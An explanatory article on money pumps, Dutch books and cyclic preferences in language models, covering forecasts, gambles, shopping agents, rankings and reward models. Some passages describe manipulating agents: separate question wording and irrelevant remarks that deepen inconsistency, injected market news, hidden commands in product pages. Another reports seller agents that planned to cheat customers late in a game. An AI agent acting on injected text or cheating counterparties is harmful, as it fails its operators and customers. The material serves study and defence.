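Economists put a price on inconsistent purchases with the money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011). The index applies to purchases made at different prices. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives an example with two goods, here called tea and coffee. In the first week tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and a consumer buys one tea and two coffees for $5, although two teas and one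 coffee would have cost $4. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys two teas and one coffee for $5, although one tea and two coffees would have cost $4.

Her purchases are inconsistent, because she paid a dollar extra for the basket with more coffee in the first week and a dollar extra for the basket with more tea in the second. A trader who knows her habits can sell her each basket in the week when it costs $5 and buy the other one for $4. He makes $2 over the two weeks and ends with the same stock. She spent $10 in all, so the index is 20%.

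For a cycle of n purchases, let x₁ to xₙ be the baskets and p₁ to pₙ the prices at which she bought them, and let p·x be the cost of basket x at prices p. The index is

[ p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁) ] / [ p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ ].

The ratio divides the trader's profit by the consumer's spending. A cycle counts only if each basket was affordable when the consumer bought the one before it, and at least one would have cost less than the basket she bought instead.

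Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. They found contradictions in 396 households, but the average index was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of a typical monthly bill of $213. Errors in the recorded prices, mainly from coupons, could account for that entire amount, so they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. They describe their trader as a fictional character and take no position on whether real traders exploit such consumers.

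The loss is real even if no trader exploits the consumer. Lanier and colleagues calculate the most that a trader could extract from a consumer's whole purchase record. They prove that this amount equals the least she can have overspent to reach the same total satisfaction, across all the well-behaved utility functions she might have. The tea and coffee drinker could have saved $2 herself by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order.

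A household's index is usually an average over its contradictory cycles. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three purchases and three such cycles, whose indices of 25%, 12.5% and 20% average about 19%. The 26 four-week periods in the grocery data allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ cycles, so Echenique and colleagues considered only cycles of up to four purchases. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that computing the exact average is impractical for large datasets. Kader estimates it by sampling, and the estimates are close to the short-cycle averages for the same households.

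This difficulty offers victims little protection, because a trader needs only one profitable cycle, while an economist computing an average must account for every cycle. Kader notes that economists have already adapted an algorithm to find the largest index of any cycle.

### Why the index needs prices and budgets

*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, which reviews several measures of inconsistency, describes the index as using "the monetary structure of budget sets". Pairwise judgments of text lack that structure. Suppose a judge model always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and all three texts cost the same. Each term in the numerator is then zero, and so is the index, although the cycle could hardly be stronger. If the texts are free, the denominator is zero too, and the index is undefined. The model's choice between two equally priced texts doesn't put a dollar value on the difference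 between them.

To apply the index to a language model, a researcher therefore has to supply prices and an income. Andrews suggests giving the model these along with a role, asking it how it would spend the money, and repeating this with different prices. The model should keep the same role throughout a test, since a grocery shopper and a pension investor have no obvious reason to make choices consistent with each other. Researchers can generate such problems in large numbers, which they can't do with human participants. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of design, with four models dividing 100 points between two accounts, or between themselves and another agent, in 25 rounds with different exchange rates.

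Andrews sees a drawback in using the money pump index to train models, because it can jump when a choice changes only slightly. If one basket in a cycle becomes barely unaffordable, the cycle's whole contribution disappears. An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, changes smoothly. It measures how far one would have to shrink the consumer's budgets, when working out what else she could have afforded, to remove the contradictions in her choices. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in each of four kinds of task, so an average cut of less than 0.3% would have been enough. Human participants in comparable experiments scored lower.

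A high score on a budget test can be less impressive than it looks, because random choices can also pass. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that spent random shares of their budgets on each product, and only three or four of the 494 contradicted themselves. Someone who spends a random share of her money on coffee still tends to buy less of it when the price goes up, as a rational consumer usually does. In a pairwise test, however, a coin-flipper produces cycles in a quarter of triads. How often random choices fail depends on the budgets, so a model's score needs to be compared with the score random choices get on the same budgets. Andrews accepts that the tests by Chen and colleagues were sensitive enough for their purpose, but points out that they used only two goods and relatively few budgets.

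Even a large index would describe a hypothetical loss in these experiments, because the 100 points exist only in the prompt and no one delivers the goods. The index would measure the share of spending that a trader could take if someone carried out the model's choices with real money.

### When a text system can trade

Some systems do carry out a model's choices. Buchanan and Foster point out that people who delegate allocation decisions to a model also give authority to the preferences that govern its choices. For a money pump to work, the system must also have money to spend, receive repeated offers and keep no record of past trades.

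The model's budget limits how much it can lose. If the shop gives it $1,000 for signs, the sign maker can sell it five at most, which is less than two full circuits. The model's authority to trade determines whether its judgment leads to a purchase. If the shop's owner has to approve each purchase, the sign maker has to persuade her too, and she may remember throwing the same sign away. The rate of offers determines how quickly the losses add up. If the shop considers one design a month and the model accepts 60% of them, a circuit takes five months on average.

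If each email starts a new context that contains only the current sign and the proposed one, the shop's model has no record of past trades. But the record can be kept outside the prompt, and a few lines of ordinary code that block buying the same design twice would stop this pump.

Unlike an assistant that only answers questions, a purchasing agent has money, the authority to trade, and a steady stream of offers, because its user wants it to spend without asking each time. Whether a trader can lead it through a cycle of trades may then depend mostly on the software around the model, including whether that software records what the agent has already bought and sold.

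## Settings where inconsistent answers can be turned to profit

Of a language model's outputs, stated probabilities most resemble market prices, because each one implies a fair price for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. If a model's probabilities contradict one another, a trader who could buy and sell at those prices could combine bets to guarantee a profit against it (a Dutch book).

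### Betting against forecasts

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated how much such a trader could make from forecasts of share prices. They drew 50 trading days from late 2025 and two stocks for each day. For each of the 100 stock-days, they showed the model the stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked about the next day's return. They split the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a smaller rise, and a rise of one standard deviation or more. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The model gave each event's probability in a separate session.

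In one set of answers, the chance of a smaller fall was 40.00%, the chance of a smaller rise was 38.33%, and the chance of one or the other was 81.67%, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader can buy a one-dollar contract on each of the first two events for 78.33 cents in total and sell one on the third for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents, an average of 1.11 cents per one-dollar contract.

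For each set of 14 answers, Andrews and Sarkar computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. This figure also measures how far the answers are from consistent. In the example, moving each of the three probabilities by 1.11 percentage points would remove the contradiction.

The mean profit from exploiting GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was 0.002067 per unit staked, or about a fifth of a cent per dollar. The profit reached a tenth of a cent per dollar on 48 of the 100 stock-days and a full cent on six. Sampling noise explains little of this, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. The other 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were more exploitable. Mistral Small 3.2 was the most exploitable, with a mean profit of 0.1994, or about 20 cents per dollar.

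Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit from inconsistencies varied almost a hundredfold across models, while the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Some of the newer models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would improve both measures and could inflate the correlation. Perfectly consistent forecasts can also be inaccurate, as when a forecaster is always certain that every stock will rise by 150%.

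A trader who writes the questions can make the model's contradictions worse. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once nearly eliminated the contradictions, so the trader would ask about each event separately. The trader could also add an irrelevant remark, since some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. One of the most effective was that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

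The profits in this experiment are calculated from measured answers. Nobody made or lost money, because the forecasts were not offers to trade. To collect the profits, a trader would need someone who had promised to bet at the model's prices. Even then, a fee of a quarter of a cent per dollar staked would exceed the average profit from GPT-OSS-120B.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as something that either exists or doesn't, because a trader who finds one can make the profit as large as he likes by raising the stakes. He can do this only if the victim will accept any stake. If an operator limits a model to $1,000 of bets, a mean profit of 0.2 cents per dollar bet earns the trader about $2.

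A model can also contradict itself when the same question is worded in two ways. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) argues that ordinary training on text encourages this. Suppose half of the training text comes from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it. The first group writes formally 60% of the time and the second 40%. A model that has learned these patterns perfectly will give the claim a 60% chance when the question is formal and 40% when it is informal. A trader can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, making 20 cents on two contracts, or 10 cents per dollar staked. (Dragonevskiy's theorem gives the profit for the pair, 0.2.) In his tests on small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, guaranteed profits across question formats and negated claims reached 0.15 per unit staked.

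A model can also disagree with its own future forecasts. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, work out how much this could cost. Suppose a model gives rain on Saturday a 60% chance. It thinks Friday's weather report is equally likely to be good or bad, and it will lower its forecast to 30% after a good report or raise it to 70% after a bad one. On average it will then give 50%, ten points less than it gives now. A trader makes three trades at the model's own prices:

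1. Today he sells the model, for $60, a contract that pays $100 if it rains.
2. Today he also buys from the model, for $50, a contract that pays on Friday whatever the model then thinks the rain contract is worth.
3. On Friday he buys a $100 rain contract from the model at that new price.

On Friday the model pays out $70 or $30 on the second contract and receives the same amount for the third. The two rain contracts cancel, so the model has lost $10 whatever the weather. If it must always hold enough cash to cover the most it might owe, it needs $110 to begin with, and it loses 9.1% of that. The general formula is

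largest certain loss, as a share of starting wealth = D / (1 + D),

where D is the largest gap between the present forecast and the average future forecast for any event, here 0.10. Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of bets under these rules can take more. This is a theorem, not a record of anyone's winnings.

These results all concern inconsistent probabilities, which a model can have without having cyclic preferences. The model that gave 40%, 38% and 82%, for example, still ranks the three contracts transitively, because numbers can always be put in order. Showing that a trader could make a Dutch book against a model therefore does not show that its choices cycle.

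### Prices for gambles and goods

Choices and prices together can form a cycle. In a preregistered 2026 experiment, a researcher gave four models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a larger one. In separate sessions, the researcher asked which gamble the model preferred and what price it would sell each for. The experiment used 28 such pairs, plus eight in which one gamble was plainly better. With three questions per pair, three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten samples of each, it took 25,920 calls.

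If a model chooses the safer gamble with probability c and prices it above the riskier one with probability v, its choices and prices conflict with probability

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

In the main format, models' choices between gambles conflicted with their prices in an average of 48.4% of comparisons at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The total is hard to interpret alone, because random choices and prices would conflict half the time. The direction of the conflicts is more informative, because random answers would make both directions equally common. At the lowest settings, models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of comparisons and did the opposite in 9.5%. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4% and 5.3%.

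The researcher also calculated the minimum conflict in the answers across all possible pairings of choices with prices. This minimum is the gap between c and v, which averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. With only ten samples per question, random answers would produce an average gap of roughly 16%, so noise could explain some of the conflict but probably not all of it.

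Suppose a model prefers an 80% chance of $10 to a 25% chance of $32, but values the first at $7 and the second at $9. A trader who owns both gambles sells the model the riskier one for $9, takes it back in exchange for the safer one, and then buys the safer one back for $7. The model is $2 poorer and the trader has both gambles again.

These trades form a preference cycle with money as the third option. If the model's prices reflect its preferences, it prefers the riskier gamble to $8, $8 to the safer gamble, and the safer gamble to the riskier one. But the researcher asked only for selling prices, and people often demand more to sell something than they would pay for it. If the model would pay only $7 for the riskier gamble, the trader makes nothing. The profit is therefore hypothetical, and any loss would fall on the operator whose money the model was spending.

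Experimenters have made such trades with people. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the same mismatch between choices and prices in 1971, and found it again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien traded against participants who showed it. The mismatches became smaller in dollar terms but remained about as common. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu found in 1990 that the mismatches largely disappeared after a few rounds of losing trades. The experimenters' gains were real but small, and the participants could learn from their losses, which a model can't do if it receives each offer in a new session.

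In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also tested whether the mismatch in people reflected cyclic preferences. They had participants choose between each gamble and a fixed sum of cash, which completes the triad without asking for a price. Only about 10% of the mismatches were cycles, and most of the others arose because people overpriced the riskier gamble. The experiment with the four models had no cash option, so it can't separate cyclic preferences from poor pricing.

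The same problem arises with ordinary goods. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item and how much one offer's price would have to change to make it exactly as good as another. They asked each question 15 times without showing the model any earlier answers.

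These answers can lose money even if the ranking of the items is transitive, because preferences over combinations of items and money can still form a cycle. Suppose three flights have the same price and, in the model's answers, flight B is worth $30 more than A, C is worth $20 more than B, but C is worth only $35 more than A. All three answers fit the same ranking, with C best and A worst. A trader can charge the traveller $30 to switch from A to B and $20 to switch from B to C, then pay $35 to switch the traveller back to A, keeping $15. The last step assumes that the model would give the same amount for the reverse switch.

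Ford and colleagues compared direct answers with such two-step sums 96 times for each model. They differed by more than chance in 6% of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B, 39% for GPT-5.5 and 69% for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen's low figure probably reflects noisier answers, since its hotel prices fitted a single set of values less well than any other model's. Gaps between the two kinds of question were more common, appearing in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. In one to six of those 48, depending on the model, the two kinds of answer clearly favoured opposite offers.

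A booking service that used one question instead of the other would therefore sometimes buy a different item. That item's seller would gain, and the traveller might lose. However, Ford and colleagues made no trades and collected no human judgments that could show which choice was right.

Buchanan and Foster estimate that risk aversion varies by nearly a factor of four across model families. A firm that lets two models trade from one account could lose money because of this difference. In a hypothetical trade using the two portfolios from the earlier example, a model with a risk aversion of 0.004 would pay about 1.6% of the investment to swap the safer portfolio for the riskier one, and a model with a risk aversion of 0.011 would pay about 4.9% to swap back. A trader dealing with both could take up to about $65 for every $1,000 invested, even though each model's preferences are transitive.

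### Agents that buy and sell

Shopping agents make real choices and sometimes spend real money, but most of the known ways to exploit them don't require a cycle of preferences. One way is to change how a choice is framed. In a classic question, people receive $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000 or nothing. Most take the $500. In another version, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most take the gamble. Both versions offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

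A trader could charge someone to switch from a certain sum to a gamble by describing the outcomes as losses, then charge them again to switch back by describing the same outcomes as gains. Unlike a money pump that exploits a true preference cycle, this stops working if every offer uses the same wording.

More capable models are not necessarily safer in these settings. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked several model families six questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus answered four of them as people typically do, which is irrational by the standard of expected utility. The older Claude 2 did so on only one. On questions about beliefs, however, the larger and newer models were more rational. All of the models tested are now old.

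*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured how a product's position and badges affect whether models choose it in a mock online shop. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each saw pages of eight products and picked one to buy. The researchers shuffled the positions, varied the prices and ratings, and assigned badges at random. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8% and 9%. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner.

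The researchers expressed these effects as prices. In their fitted formula, the badge lets a seller multiply the price by

e^(effect of the badge / sensitivity to price)

without losing sales. For Claude this is e^(1.060/1.623), or 1.92, so a $20 stapler with the badge sells as well as the same stapler without it at about $10.40. The seller and the marketplace gain from this and the shopper overpays. Yet the formula gives every listing a single score, which rules out a lasting cycle among listings whose badges and positions stay the same.

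A marketplace could still use the badge to imitate a money pump by moving it back and forth between two similar products and inviting the agent to exchange one for the other each time. Allouah and colleagues did not test this, because their agent bought only once per page.

Sellers can also gain by rewording their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude was the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the best one added 23.6 points. These gains were measured in a simulated shop and came at the expense of the other sellers. The shopper lost only if the rewritten product was a worse buy.

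An attacker can also do harm without profiting. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) simulated competing firms that let language models set their prices. One firm could edit the market news that its rival's model read. Demand never changed, and the prompt already described it fully, so a remark about a stagnating market carried no information. With Google's Gemma 2 9B in a market of two firms, such a remark turned the average firm's profit of about 21 cents a round into a loss of about 22 cents, based on the paper's profit index and demand formula.

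The attacker must have been worse off too. The rival could lose at most 50 cents a round, because each unit cost a dollar to make, the lowest permitted price was 50 cents, and a firm could sell at most one unit a round. Combined losses were about 43 cents, so the attacker's profit was at most 7 cents, well below the earlier average. The buyers gained from prices below cost. Other models reacted less, and the effect on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was not statistically significant.

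Sellers can also profit from what buyers don't know. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which the seller, like a mechanic, knows better than the buyer what service the buyer needs. Sellers with selfish instructions, or none, often provided too little service or charged for work they hadn't done. In all but two conditions, buyers still kept more of the gains from trade than in comparable human experiments, because competition pushed prices down. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), every model playing a seller produced plans to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad reputation would no longer matter. This result concerns plans rather than profits, and the victims' preferences could be transitive.

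Sponsored or hidden instructions can also harm a shopper without a preference cycle. If an operator tells a shopping agent to favour a partner's products, or a seller hides a command in a product page, the shopper loses because the agent is following someone else's wishes. A cycle would do little to help the person who wrote the instructions.

In theory, negotiation offers more opportunity to exploit a cycle of preferences. Suppose an agent is buying a van and prefers package C to A, B to C, and A to B, where the packages differ in delivery date, warranty and equipment. The seller offers to change A to C for an extra $50, then C to B for another $50, then B to A for another $50. If the agent accepts each change, it signs for package A at $150 more than the first quote, and the seller has needed only one sale. But the first quote is usually still in the conversation, and an agent that compares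 the final contract with it will see the extra charge.

To attribute a loss to a preference cycle, a researcher would have to keep the wording, positions, badges and instructions fixed, give the agent accurate information, and show that the agent still paid to trade around the cycle. None of these market experiments did that. The losses they recorded are evidence that a seller can exploit buying agents, but not that the seller does so through preference cycles.

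### Rankings and knockouts

A contest between language models is further from a market, because the contestants exchange nothing. A cycle can still give the organiser control over the result. Suppose a judge model prefers system X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each on 60% of a large set of instructions. An organiser who ranks the systems by their win rate against a single baseline gets a different winner with each one:

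| Baseline | Win rate of X | Win rate of Y | Win rate of Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 40% | 60% | Z |
| Y | 60% | 50% | 40% | X |
| Z | 40% | 60% | 50% | Y |

Each system comes first when the baseline is the system it beats. If every pair is compared, all three tie with an average win rate of 50%.

Suppose a judge prefers system X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. In a knockout tournament among the three, the system that sits out the first match always wins. If X plays Y first, for example, X wins and then loses to Z. The organiser can therefore choose the winner by choosing which system sits out.

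This control depends on deciding each match over many instructions. If a single verdict decides each match, the system that sits out wins only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52% of the time. It would win 50% of the time even if all three systems were equally good, because it has one match fewer to win, so a mild cycle adds only two percentage points to the advantage of sitting out.

The developer of the winning system gains reputation and perhaps takes customers from its rivals, whose reputations suffer, and users may pick a system that is no better than the others. Xu and colleagues measured how rankings shift with the baseline, but they found no cycles among systems once they averaged the verdicts, so the example of an organiser who can pick any of three winners is hypothetical.

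The same effect could decide a purchase. Suppose a booking agent compares hotels one after another and keeps whichever it prefers from each pair. If its preferences among three hotels form a stable cycle, it will book the one it sees last, whatever the order of the first two, just as the system that sits out wins the knockout. A hotel could therefore gain a booking by paying to be shown last, without anyone having to lead the agent around the cycle.

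### Revision without end

An agent that revises text may have no opponent. Many such agents write a new version, compare it with the old one and keep the better one. A sensible rule is to stop when the new version loses. With a transitive judge and three drafts, the agent can make at most two improvements before it reaches the best draft. If the judge's preferences among the drafts form a cycle and the agent always tries the draft that beats the current one, the rule does not guarantee that it will stop.

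If the judge accepts each change with probability p, the average number of accepted changes before the first rejection is

p / (1 − p).

An agent that accepts each change with 60% probability makes an average of 1.5 changes before it first refuses, which is less than one full circuit of three. At 90% the average is nine changes, or three circuits, and at 99% it is 99. With greedy selection and the same prompts each time, the agent never stops unless the operator has set a limit.

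As with the essay that went back to its first draft, the agent wastes computing and time, and only the seller of the computing can gain. The calculation assumes that the agent keeps returning to the same three drafts. A real agent usually writes new text each time, so it is more likely to move among different drafts of similar quality than to repeat the same ones, and its operator may mistake the changes for progress.

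## Methods that remove cycles or allow for them

A developer whose judge model gives cyclic verdicts may want a usable ranking despite the cycles, a model that can represent the cycles, or a judge that produces fewer of them. These aims require different methods, and a method can achieve one without making the judge harder to exploit.

### Rankings from a cyclic judge

Xu and colleagues used a round-robin tournament to stop AlpacaEval's rankings from depending on the choice of baseline. The judge compared every pair of systems on every instruction. They then added up the judge's win probabilities for each pair and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the totals.

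They checked the result against the human votes on Chatbot Arena. One of their measures, the Kendall correlation, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 20 systems and no ties, we can use it to calculate how many pairs the two rankings order differently.

| Ranking | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs ordered differently from Arena, out of 190 |
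|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The tournament brought a net improvement of four or five pairs. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers brought a much larger improvement, so the use of a single baseline was not AlpacaEval's main problem.

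The tournament also requires 190 matchups instead of 19. To reduce the number, Xu and colleagues propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, a scheme for adding a system to an existing leaderboard. It borrows from binary search and from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results. It chooses each opponent using the current Bradley–Terry scores, concentrating on systems close to the newcomer's apparent level. Adding a system to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five matchups instead of 20. In repeated trials with randomly selected systems, the scheme agreed with Chatbot Arena almost exactly as well as the full tournament did, although Xu and colleagues tested it only without the length correction.

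Skipping matchups makes the ranking depend on transitivity again, because results against five opponents have to predict results against the other 15. That was reasonable for these 20 systems, which formed no cycles once the verdicts were averaged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley–Terry model also assumes transitivity, and consider it adequate for the same reason.

Neither scheme changes the judge. If three systems beat one another in a cycle, the tournament scores them as tied, but the judge still gives the same cyclic verdicts when it compares them one pair at a time.

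When there is a cycle, the choice of entrants can also change the tournament's result. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each 60% of the time, and someone enters an exact copy of Z. Y now has two opponents it usually beats, so its average win rate rises from 50% to 53%. Z and its copy each average 50%, and X falls to 47%. The developer of Y could therefore win by entering a second system like Z.

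*Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) mentions combining several judge models, averaging over different orders of the documents, and using sorting algorithms as other remedies for intransitive judgments. Sorting saves comparisons by inferring some results from others, so it can miss a cycle. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, an algorithm that compares A with B and then B with C puts A first without comparing A with C. If it had compared B with C and then C with A, it would have put B first.

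### What a single score can represent

Developers often use pairwise comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train a language model to write responses that score highly. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

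A single score cannot represent a cycle, for the same reason that no score fitted the phone shopper's choices. If there are no cycles or ties, the responses can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, and the number of opponents a response beats can serve as its score. This score correctly predicts which response in each pair is preferred, but it may misstate the win rates.

Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that if at least three people each rank the responses at random, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Their proof covers uniform rankings and a family of uneven distributions. The existence of one cycle is a weak condition, however. When three people rank three responses uniformly at random, their majority verdicts form a cycle only one time in 18, though 20 responses ranked this way still contain about 63 cyclic triads on average.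 People who judge real answers usually agree more than random rankings do, so the theorem shows that reward models have a limit but not how often they reach it in practice.

One alternative is to train directly on pairwise win rates. In Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, two language models compete, each trying to write responses that a preference model favours over the other's. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) applies a related idea to judge models that evaluate several qualities. The aim is to maximise how often the judge prefers a model's responses to those of its worst-case opponent, which remains well defined when preferences cycle.

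Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A model that always answers A loses to C 70% of the time, but a model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution mixes at least three responses whenever no single response beats all the others. The solution gives a model a principled way to choose from the whole set, but it doesn't stop a trader from exploiting an agent that follows the original pairwise preferences by offering it swaps one pair at a time.

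### A score that can go in a circle

The mixture of Bradley–Terry models produces cycles by averaging several rankings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent cycles directly with their General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version each vector has two numbers, x and y, and the score of A over B is

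s(A over B) = x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B.

The chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the model's score for A against B, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score (skew-symmetry). The model therefore has no position bias, and every response ties with itself.

If the vectors have a length of 1, the score equals the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. A response beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle:

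- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Their scores are

- A over B: 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- B over C: (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- C over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

so each response beats the next about 70% of the time.

A sine can't exceed 1, which would limit every win rate to 73%. The model therefore multiplies the score by a factor that it computes from the prompt. A factor of 2.5 would raise the win rates in the example to about 90%. For more complicated preferences, the vectors contain several pairs of numbers, and the model adds the scores from each pair. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs, this can reproduce any set of skew-symmetric scores. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every y equals 1, so the score is x_A − x_B.

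The General Preference Model also takes little computation, because it processes each response once and then compares the resulting vectors with simple arithmetic. A model that reads two responses together can also represent cycles, but it has to process every pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four sets of cyclic preferences they built from ratings of honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, against 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. A Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, which can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so 63% is close to the best it could do, although Zhang and colleagues describe its results as random guessing. The 100% result is good evidence that the tested model can represent cycles but weaker evidence that it can predict new ones, because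 the test comparisons came from the same dataset as the training comparisons.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the new model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. These comparisons don't form cycles, so the gain probably comes from the extra flexibility of vectors.

The benefits for training were less clear. Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of preference model to train a Llama-3-8B model and compared the results in 12 settings. The vector model gave a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval in all 12, but a lower length-corrected win rate in 10 of them, evidently because its feedback had encouraged longer answers. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same vectors and skew-symmetric score in reinforcement learning.

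### Separating the ranking from the cycle

If each response is represented by a vector of two numbers, no response can beat all three members of a cycle. A response beats only those within half a turn of it in one direction, and no half-turn contains all three members. Yet a judge could easily prefer one excellent answer to three mediocre ones that form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that vectors of four or more numbers can represent some such cases, but that for any fixed length, there are cycles for which no vector can represent a response that beats every member.

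Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the vector score:

s(A over B) = r_A − r_B + cyclic score of A over B.

Suppose A, B and C have equal rewards and the vectors from the earlier example, and a fourth response, D, has a reward 2 points higher. The cyclic score lies between −1 and 1 when the prompt's factor is 1, so D's total score against each of the others lies between 1 and 3. D therefore beats each of them at least 73% of the time, while A, B and C still beat one another in a cycle.

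Huang and colleagues trained both models on artificial data that contained this pattern. The hybrid learned to identify the best response sooner than the General Preference Model with four-number vectors, and its final accuracy was higher. With two-number vectors, the General Preference Model failed to learn the cycles, as expected from the geometry.

The hybrid gained little on ordinary data. On RewardBench 2, which asks a model to pick the best of four answers, it scored 57.6% with a small base model and 71.0% with a larger one, 1.23 and 0.85 percentage points above the best alternative. Gains this small are hard to attribute to cycles, because the hybrid's average score changed by similar amounts when Huang and colleagues removed single design features, from a 1.14-point drop to a 0.58-point rise. One of these reduced versions scored higher than any full version.

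They also developed a training method that emphasises the ranking at first and gradually adds the cyclic part. With the settings they used, the cyclic part had no weight in the first round of training and 42% of its normal weight in the third, so much of the training signal was an ordinary ranking, even in the method's best results. With the smaller preference model, the resulting language model won 46.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 40.9% for training with Bradley–Terry rewards and 42.1% with the General Preference Model.

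The ranking and cyclic parts also did not separate cleanly. The theory requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking, so its size is not a reliable measure of how cyclic the preferences are.

Representing cycles more accurately does not protect an agent from a money pump. A shopping agent that used the three vectors to decide on swaps would accept each step of the cycle about 70% of the time. An ordinary reward model would be safer, as long as each item's score stayed the same from offer to offer, but an agent using it would contradict at least one of the judge's preferences in every cycle.

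### Training judges to be consistent

Keeping earlier answers in the context can make a model consistent within one conversation, but training can change its answers in fresh contexts too. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method, REPAIR, that removes contradictions from the training data. It scores each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons. It then ranks the items by score and trains the model on all the comparisons that the ranking implies.

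The researchers tested REPAIR on human comparisons of summaries. In this data, 98.4% of five-item sets already had no cycle, so they added noise by flipping 10% of the training labels. They then trained Llama-3-8B on either the noisy comparisons or the repaired ones.

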